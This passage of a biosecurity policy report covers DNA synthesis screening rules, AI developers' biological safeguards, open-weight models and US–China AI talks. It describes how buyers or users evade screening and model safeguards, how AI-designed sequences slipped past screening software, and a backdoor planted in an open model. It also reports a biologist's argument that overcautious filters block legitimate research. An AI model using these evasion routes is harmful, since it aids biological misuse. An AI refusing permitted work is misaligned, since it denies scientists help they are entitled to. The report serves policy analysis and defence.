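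The 80% and 90% are illustrative, but they resemble real ambitions. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list what Sentinel Bio, their non-profit organisation, wants to achieve by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of companies would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. (That second target counts companies that pass, so it is not quite the same as catching 90% of orders.)

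*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known sellers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Large firms also sell more than small ones, so the share of DNA that is screened is probably much higher than the share of sellers that screen. But a malicious buyer has no reason to choose a seller by its size, and even if 95% of 700 sellers screened, that buyer could still try the other 35.

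So far the buyer has given up after one refusal. If he instead keeps trying random sellers and none of them reports him, his chance of success rises from 28% to 48% after two attempts and 81% after five. Suppose instead that sellers report every refusal, and that half the reports lead the police to him before he can place another order. Even if he keeps trying indefinitely, his chance of success is then 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.72 × 0.5), or about 44%. If every report led the police to him in time, it would stay at 28%.

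Reporting doesn't stop a buyer who knows which sellers don't screen, because those sellers have nothing to report. The useful measure against him is to keep their identities secret. If he has a 50% chance of finding out who they are and otherwise has to guess, his first order gets through 64% of the time instead of always. Guessing also exposes him to the sellers that do report, so secrecy and reporting work much better together than either does alone.

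Sentinel Bio makes such uncertainty one of its goals for 2030, alongside wider coverage. The goal is awkward for a regulator because honest researchers need to know which sellers meet the rules, and any public list of approved sellers reveals something about the rest. Secrecy can also fail suddenly if someone finds and publishes a gap, whereas sellers that install screening systems usually keep them.

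The arithmetic treats each attempt as independent, but real sellers often use similar software, so they may refuse or miss the same orders. The arithmetic also counts receiving the DNA as success, although Aum's history suggests that much could still go wrong afterwards.

### From guidance to binding rules

The American government's 2010 guidance, the first in the world, asked sellers to screen orders but didn't require them to. The 2023 revision was also voluntary, but it covered shorter sequences, RNA as well as DNA, and the makers of benchtop machines.

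The government first tried to compel screening through research funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the federal health preparedness agency, the White House decided in 2024 that scientists who took federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, only from companies that followed the government's screening framework. But companies certified their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a short statement that the company complies and will update the statement if that changes. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to develop tests, but had not done so when President Trump cancelled the order that called for them in January 2025.

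The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the framework within about three months and to strengthen enforcement. It also called for a strategy to reach buyers who receive no federal money. After the deadlines passed, some researchers told Epstein and his co-authors they thought the 2023 guidance applied again, while others thought it had lapsed too. In October 2026, Ram (2026) was still warning companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter stage of the old framework was due on 13 October, although the promised instructions for it had never appeared.

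GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) records that on 3 June 2026, during the wait, a group of biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for a law requiring screening and record-keeping. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the signatories. The Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs proteins with AI, also signed.

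The letter argued that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, so lack of knowledge, which has kept most people from making biological weapons, may become less of an obstacle. Screening DNA orders would remain a physical barrier, and the signatories considered it one of the most effective and least restrictive available. They wanted the same rules for every manufacturer, with records that investigators could trace, and they asked Congress to act in its current session.

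Answering questions well is different from coaching a novice through an experiment, so the letter's evidence supports little more than the "may" in its claim. The AI executives also gave up very little by signing. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that the burden of screening falls mostly on DNA companies and hardly at all on AI developers, who have separate decisions to make about safeguards on their own models. But many DNA companies were asking for the same law, so it is hard to dismiss the letter as one industry trying to impose a burden on another.

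### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

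- run orders of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test both software and suppliers by posing as an adversary. This replaces the self-certification of 2024. Verified screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting will no longer depend on whether a company is willing to inform on a customer.

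The policy goes further than its predecessor on benchtop machines. The 2024 framework covered their sale, but a laboratory could then use a machine without any seller's oversight. Under the new rules, a machine must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline.

Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, also applies. The requirements take effect in stages and come fully into force in October 2027.

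These rules depend on federal funding, so private laboratories, companies and individuals are free to buy from anyone. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI finds nothing in it that requires them to screen private customers, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to take part. This doesn't fit the threat well, because someone like Aum's Seiichi Endo would not have applied for a government grant. The policy would affect him only if his supplier also sold to universities and found it simpler to screen every customer. Many suppliers probably will, since running two systems is a nuisance, but he would look for one that doesn't.

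Two bills in Congress would close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, in the United States to screen orders and verify customers. The Department of Commerce would draw up the list of dangerous sequences. The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). It is also bipartisan, and ChinaTalk describes it as narrower. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation.

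A law would also last longer than the November policy, which a future president can rewrite as easily as Trump replaced the framework before it. NIST's duties also depend on funding.

### What screening still misses

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers what several specialists told *Science* about the policy. Kevin Esvelt welcomed it and said it would make misuse harder. But he found some of the key wording vague and thought the length threshold left a gap that a determined buyer could exploit. He also regretted that the policy covers only federally funded researchers, and hoped companies would respond by screening all customers, which would make misuse harder for a skilled person working alone.

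Gronvall worried instead that the policy applies only in the United States and concentrates on synthetic DNA, when biologists have many other ways to alter an organism. Its rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and many are already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange those machines, but they don't have to. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospitals, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

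Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, said the change from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

Tests of existing screening have given mixed results. In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues found that most of the companies they tried would ship material that, in their view, should have raised questions. Several belonged to the consortium. The consortium replied that the test was misleading, because the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had checked the customer correctly. That objection is reasonable, because customer checks are supposed to let trusted laboratories through. But it is less reassuring about insiders, who also order in the name of a trusted laboratory.

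The most discussed weakness came to light in October 2025, when researchers from Microsoft, two large DNA manufacturers, and several security organisations showed that AI protein-design tools could produce dangerous sequences that some screening software missed. Most software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and the AI designs differed enough from those in the databases to escape detection. The same researchers then helped write a fix. Epstein and his colleagues report that the updated software flagged all but 3% of the malicious sequences.

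This is good evidence that screening can adapt, but the repair helps only sellers that install it, so the companies least interested in screening are the slowest to benefit. Also, the people who found the problem were defenders and had time to fix it before they published. Joshua and colleagues at Sentinel Bio write that further advances in the six months to November 2026, including AI systems that can act on their own, may already have made many current screening methods inadequate without more repairs. They remain optimistic, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

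In the longer term, screening could check what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. In 2010 a panel of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could predict from a sequence alone whether it would be dangerous. Prediction has improved since, and Mehta and Hopkins report encouraging results from NIST's work on measuring what screening software can detect. They expect standards based on what the software can detect to stay useful longer than those based on a fixed list.

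### Can market access replace a treaty?

Other governments are moving in the same direction at different speeds. Mehta and Hopkins describe three of them:

| | What the rules would do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ask sellers and buyers to follow screening guidance | In place since October 2024, but voluntary |
| European Union | Require all sellers and manufacturers to screen, with audits and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
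| New Zealand | Require screening by private companies | Stalled by a dispute over other parts of the bill, on genetically modified organisms |

China and India have large markets and no national screening policy. Nobody is negotiating a treaty on screening, and the long dispute over Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that some members would see a common screening rule as one more barrier to technology they were promised.

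Mehta and Hopkins think a treaty may be unnecessary. American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so a foreign company that wants their business must follow American rules. Once it has paid for a screening system, it may as well screen every order. They estimate that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. A shared technical standard, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, would let a seller satisfy several governments with one certificate.

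This approach has an advantage over the talks in Geneva because no single country can block it. There is also some evidence that companies will cooperate across political divides for commercial reasons. BGI and Tsingke, two of China's largest DNA companies, belong to the consortium and say they follow its rules, although no Chinese law requires them to.

But the estimate of half depends on rules that cover the whole American market, and the November policy covers only the federally funded part. Even if half of all orders went through screening that caught 90% of the dangerous ones, a dangerous order placed at random would get through 55% of the time, and an informed buyer would go to the unscreened half of the market. ChinaTalk, which puts China's share of the world's DNA sellers at about 34%, makes the same objection to an American rule without a Chinese one. Mistrust between the two countries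 also discourages companies from warning each other about suspicious customers, which makes it easier for a refused buyer to try another seller.

Making screening a condition of market access influences defectors only if they want something from that market. It will probably make screening normal among large exporters within a few years, especially if the European law passes and a seller has to give up both markets to avoid the rules. It gives a small company that sells cheaply to customers at home no reason to screen. Such companies matter a great deal to the weakest-link problem, even though they account for little of the trade.

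Only their own governments could still get the sellers that do not take part to screen orders. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" controls, which a government could reasonably interpret to include DNA screening. This would not require a new treaty, but the 1540 Committee cannot force governments to do it.

Persuasion may be easier than it sounds. Zakaria and her co-authors find that many sellers in poorer countries have no screening rules mainly because their governments have not considered the question, and seldom because anyone opposes them. The organisations SecureDNA and IBBIS give away screening software, but sellers still need a trained person to investigate matches, which is the more expensive part. Somebody would have to pay for that training and provide it in several dozen countries, and IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full time on securing DNA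 synthesis.

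## AI developers' biological safeguards and the spread of open models

An AI company that answers questions about viruses is in much the same position as a company that sells DNA. Both can see who is asking and what they want, and both can refuse, but refusing does little good if a rival says yes. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer can never withdraw it after publishing it, whereas a careless DNA seller can start screening orders at any time.

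How much this matters depends on *uplift*, the amount by which an AI system increases a person's ability to do a harmful task. It hardly matters who publishes models that add little to an ordinary internet search. But if models add a great deal, the leading companies' safeguards protect people only until somebody publishes a model that is about as capable.

### Thresholds and tests

In June 2026, AI executives asked Congress to make DNA screening mandatory, but they work under looser rules. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary. Each large developer decides in advance which abilities would require stronger protection, and tests new models for those abilities before release.

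Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns weapons that somebody has made before, and CB-2 concerns new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a digest of one of Anthropic's system cards (the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks), a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI similarly distinguishes "High" capability, which would help a novice create a known threat, from "Critical" capability, which would help an expert create a new one.

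In the formula from the discussion of Bostrom, a model that crosses CB-1 increases the number of people able to attack, while one that crosses CB-2 mainly increases the harm an already capable team could do.

Anthropic first applied stricter protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and called this a precaution. It now treats its main models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities, but says that none has reached CB-2. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its finding on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

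The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. Under the newer wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it appears to raise the threshold, which companies are free to do when they write their own.

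Many of the tests are benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can mark. An older comparison, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, values benchmarks because they allow comparisons between companies. But a would-be attacker has to do more than answer questions, so developers also ask experts to work with a model and judge how much it would help an attacker.

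This makes the results depend on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it notes that Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, and that only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that in one automated test, the humans Anthropic compared with the model had two to ten times its resources, so the model may be more capable than the test suggested. Anthropic gave outside testers an early version of Mythos 5.1 to check for other dangers, but has not disclosed any such check for CB risk.

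The reviewers want an independent assessor to see all the private data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They take the procedure from a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on a recent Anthropic risk report. Anthropic already has a trust that can request an outside review of these reports, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not do so for the August 2026 edition.

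### Filters, vetted users and shared warnings

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add other protections in case a model answers anyway. Anthropic listed its protections in May 2025. Programs called classifiers scan conversations as they happen and can block them. Staff review stored conversations, decide who gets an exemption, pay people who report weaknesses, gather intelligence on threats and fix faults quickly.

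Exemptions matter because vaccine researchers routinely ask many of the questions that worry AI developers. A laboratory that passes vetting can get answers the public can't, just as DNA suppliers check customers before filling their orders. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Google DeepMind hopes to offer trusted access to its models through Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

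Some biologists think the whole approach is misguided. In Summarised Essays' *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), an anonymous biologist argues that all technology is dual use, so Anthropic should have to show that biology with AI is unusually harmful relative to its benefits before it blocks legitimate questions. Vetting partly addresses this complaint, at least for scientists at well-known universities. It does less for a student at a small college abroad, who may turn to an open-weight model instead. Overcautious filters thus push honest users towards the models with the least protection.

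Monitoring has detected suspicious use of AI models. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes five cases from a September 2026 company report. Users had evaded limits on where the service is available and disguised the purpose of their research. Neither action proves that they wanted to hurt anyone, and the public has only Anthropic's account. But no company could have noticed similar behaviour by someone running a downloaded model at home.

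The safeguards also fail sometimes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers one lapse that the company disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic used another model to search the chats, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the lapse very probably did not raise the risk, but concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have gained access without the filters as an insider. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low".

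A user blocked by one company can try the next, so companies have reason to warn one another. The largest American developers formed the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying AI abilities. The Forum also studies risks that no single product creates. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers what could happen when AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks, use specialised software for designing biological material. The Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models do not belong to the Forum.

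### How much models help a novice

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. This raised the worry that such a model could supply the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

The best test so far is a randomised trial that the Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instruction. Half could use only the internet,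 while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

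With so few successes, chance could easily have determined which group did better. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because its designers had expected the tasks to be much easier. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the data suggest "with some confidence" that the models did not have a large effect.

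Other results lean towards a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and his co-authors combined all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

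If we assume, very roughly, that AI increased the number of people able to carry out an attack by the same factor, the illustrative 3% yearly chance from 30,000 capable people would rise to about 4%, or to nearly 8% at the top of the range. That would be serious, but much less so than the effect of a hundredfold increase in capable people.

The result may already be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not test whether anyone could combine the steps into one project, so success in it would not have shown that a participant could carry out an attack.

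If the novices failed because they lacked the hands-on skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, a more capable chatbot would help only a little. But SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so part of what protected the public in 2025 was probably temporary.

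The benefit is much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the best results from them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

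Evidence from later models comes mostly from the companies. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it in Anthropic's 2025 trial on planning how to acquire a weapon, but such trials typically had about ten participants. In 2026 Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on written virology tasks. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without, though none of their plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a large laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with experts, who are closer to being able to carry out an attack and may gain more from AI help.

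### What a four-month lead is worth

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

Open models' lag differs between fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap on those benchmarks would really be nearly eight months. None of these figures is specific to biology.

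Still, two months after Claude Opus 4 became the first model to get Anthropic's stricter protections, an open-weight model appeared that beat its Epoch score of about 143. By April 2026, another had scored slightly higher than GPT-5, the strongest model in the trial by Hong and his co-authors. That trial was run with the models' classifiers switched off, so its results may be a better guide to what people can now download for free than to what the leading companies sell.

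Once a model's weights are public, its developer's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Public release also weakens the incentive to protect closed models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* distinguishes a model's absolute risk from its marginal risk, the risk it adds when rivals already offer something similar. If a comparable model is available elsewhere, another one without safeguards adds little risk, and its developer can truthfully say so. Every developer can use the same argument, so the total danger keeps growing while each release looks nearly harmless.

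The agreement among the leading companies therefore mostly delays the risk. Suppose a new ability creates a 1% chance of an attack each year once it is available without safeguards. The table shows the approximate chance of an attack in the three years after a closed model first has the ability, assuming that safeguards work perfectly until an open-weight model has it too.

| | No new defences | Defences that halve the risk, ready after four months |
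|---|---|---|
| An unguarded model is available at once | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Safeguards delay it by four months | 2.7% | 1.3% |

The delay alone removes about a ninth of the risk, and the defences remove much more. The delay may matter more because it allows time for a warning. If a developer finds that its closed model can do something dangerous, it can tell governments and DNA companies months before everyone has that ability.

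Four months is long enough to update screening software and alert the people who run it, but too short for most government action, as the delays to the American DNA screening policy showed. In its proposals to governments, Anthropic itself recognises that safeguards on models won't be enough. It asks for legal duties on developers, including outside testing, and for public investment to make a biological attack harder to carry out (Anthropic 2026).

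### The case for publishing weights

A developer may publish weights because it wants customers or because it believes that open models do more good than harm. Publishing them doesn't make it a malicious actor, or necessarily a defector.

Scientists can study an open-weight model, repeat one another's experiments on the same version and adapt it to their own work. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to an outside company. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the Evo models, which generate DNA sequences, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and Hindustan Times reports that 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Forkast, a trade publication, notes that Evo 2 is free to download. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls the virus experiment "yet another powerful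 warning sign".

Open models also help defenders. A public health laboratory with a poor internet connection, or in a country that the leading companies don't serve, can still run a downloaded model to analyse an outbreak.

Open models also keep a few companies and their governments from deciding who may use an important technology. The anonymous biologist says that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation of AI, the US government responded with export controls. A vaccine institute in Brazil or Indonesia might reasonably prefer a somewhat weaker model that nobody can switch off. This concern about concentrated control is a milder version of the objection to Bostrom's surveillance state.

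Outside scrutiny is a weaker argument for open models than it sounds, because people can learn little from reading a model's billions of numbers. Help Net Security reports that security researchers planted a hidden fault in a popular open-weight model and concluded that almost nothing in ordinary use would detect it. Access to the weights does help researchers find problems, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find them all.

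Supporters of open models have a strong case for most uses. But a few dangerous abilities come in the same file as many useful ones, and a developer who publishes the file cannot restrict it to honest people.

### Making open models less dangerous

Because a model learns from its training data, one remedy is for developers to remove documents about a narrow set of hazards before training begins. Evo 2's developers left out data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained language models on text after filtering out material related to biological threats. The models knew much less about those subjects but did about as well on unrelated ones, and this remained true through a good deal of further training.

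Leaving dangerous material out of training suits open-weight models better than adding a filter to the finished model, because every copy lacks the knowledge. Closed developers can do the same, and Mowshowitz says in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker on the most worrying biological tasks partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. But this approach offers little protection against people who already have the knowledge, and it may not last as models get better at reasoning from general science. It also makes models less useful to people developing vaccines against dangerous viruses, though they could get vetted access to a closed model instead.

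Developers can also test for the worst case before they publish. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a private copy to be as capable as possible at harmful biology. The copy did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and not much better than open-weight models already available. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the models. The test is a good idea, but judging a new model against what is already public leads to the marginal-risk problem. Developers could avoid this problem by setting a fixed limit beyond which they would not publish, whatever their rivals had done.

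The law does little to encourage either measure. According to Forkast, the White House's AI framework of August 2026 leaves open-weight models out of federal security review. The review therefore covers only models whose developers can still add safeguards after release.

### If some developers never join

An agreement among the leading companies still helps, but mainly with new abilities. Their models are the first to approach CB-2, and as long as they remain ahead, careful testing and vetted access keep the most dangerous help out of general circulation for some months. This delay recurs with each new generation of models, so attackers who rely on open models are always using somewhat older ones. They also lose the convenience of a hosted service, which matters more to a disorganised group than to a skilled one.

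The agreement can't do much about abilities that open-weight models already have. Strict filters on closed models for those abilities mostly inconvenience honest biologists, although blocking accounts may still catch a careless attacker. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND recommends nine measures and does not expect any single safeguard to be enough. DNA screening, for instance, can still stop someone who got all his advice from a downloaded model.

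The companies could make their agreement more useful by asking less of those outside it. A developer whose business depends on publishing weights will not agree to stop, but it might agree to filter its training data, test for the worst case and share the results. These steps cost little compared with training a large model, and they would preserve nearly all the benefits of openness. One refusal would still leave a gap, as it does with DNA sellers. But perhaps a dozen or two companies can train a model close to the best, far fewer than sell DNA, so it is at least conceivable that all of them would take part. Many of those outside the Frontier Model Forum are Chinese, and China has "embraced" open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

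## Talks between the United States and China on AI dangers

American companies have the most capable closed models, and Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight ones. An agreement covering both kinds of model would probably need the support of both governments. The two governments began talking about AI dangers in 2026 while competing hard over the technology, and they have published very little about what the talks will cover.

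### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, the American side talked mainly about third parties. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promising a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in the software of banks and other companies, and that officials feared at the time that criminals or terrorists would exploit the model for cyberattacks. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Beijing confirmed the following week that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue. But The Next Web found no schedule or signed text,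 and said the two sides had discussed the misuse of models only in outline.

In September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, and at the end of the visit the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI. It will cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The channel is meant to stop serious incidents from escalating. Infocom (2026), a Greek publication, points out that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

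The Chinese account of the meeting came a little closer to addressing malicious actors. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry's summary, in which Xi says the two sides can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He could have meant misuse by terrorists, careless companies or the American military.

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

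Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent was more specific, saying in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the presidents agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

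The two countries discussed AI at the highest level in November. None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the new dialogue among officials or any exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether that work has started. Going by what Bessent said in May and Xi in September, misuse by third parties is on the agenda in general terms, but none of the accounts mentions biological weapons.

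### Why third parties should be easier

Suppose that a pandemic started by terrorists would cost each country 1,000 units of wealth, and that a safety measure in either country, such as screening DNA orders, would cut the chance of one by half a percentage point. The measure saves each country 5, whichever country pays for it. If it costs 3, each should adopt it even if the other does nothing. If it costs 6, a country that acts alone loses 1, but if both act, each saves 10 and spends 6. They then need an agreement, as in the public goods game, because each would prefer the other to pay. But neither has to fear that the other will exploit its restraint to get ahead.

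A limit on AI development is risky for a country that follows it if its rival does not. If the United States slowed development of its best models for six months and China did not, China would catch up, and both governments think leading in AI matters a great deal. "Both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but she thought competition made it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

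The talks so far fit this reasoning only partly. The one specific commitment from Shenzhen limits what the two states may do, while the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent promised in May has not appeared. The military commitment probably required little of either government, since neither wants software to start a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also found that neither had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A serious protocol on non-state actors would require each government to regulate its own companies, which is harder than issuing a statement by two presidents.

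### The nuclear precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way at a much worse time. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American forces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature the next year. It required members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections, while the superpowers only had to negotiate in good faith about their own arsenals.

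The United States and the Soviet Union later cooperated on particular cases. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, both joined a group of suppliers that agreed on export rules. In 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed it, several governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test did not take place. South Africa still built a few bombs, which it dismantled around 1990. The two countries had already agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Bessent proposed much the same thing for AI.

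But the third parties in the nuclear case were mostly governments that wanted a bomb for security or prestige. The superpowers could offer them reactors, alliances and some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. These governments were potential defectors in this report's terms, and incentives worked on many of them, but none of these incentives would appeal to a group that wants mass death.

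Nuclear materials were also easier to control than biological ones, and much easier than an AI model's file, which anyone can copy.

The most important difference between nuclear non-proliferation and the present talks is that keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons protected the position of both superpowers, while restricting open-weight models would fall most heavily on Chinese developers, who use them to win customers abroad, and would spare American companies that sell closed ones. China also has to consider its partners. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that in July China launched an organisation for cooperation on AI with 29 countries and pitched it to the developing world as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, one of its founders, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments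 of denial of technology". Countries without nuclear weapons have long made similar complaints about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

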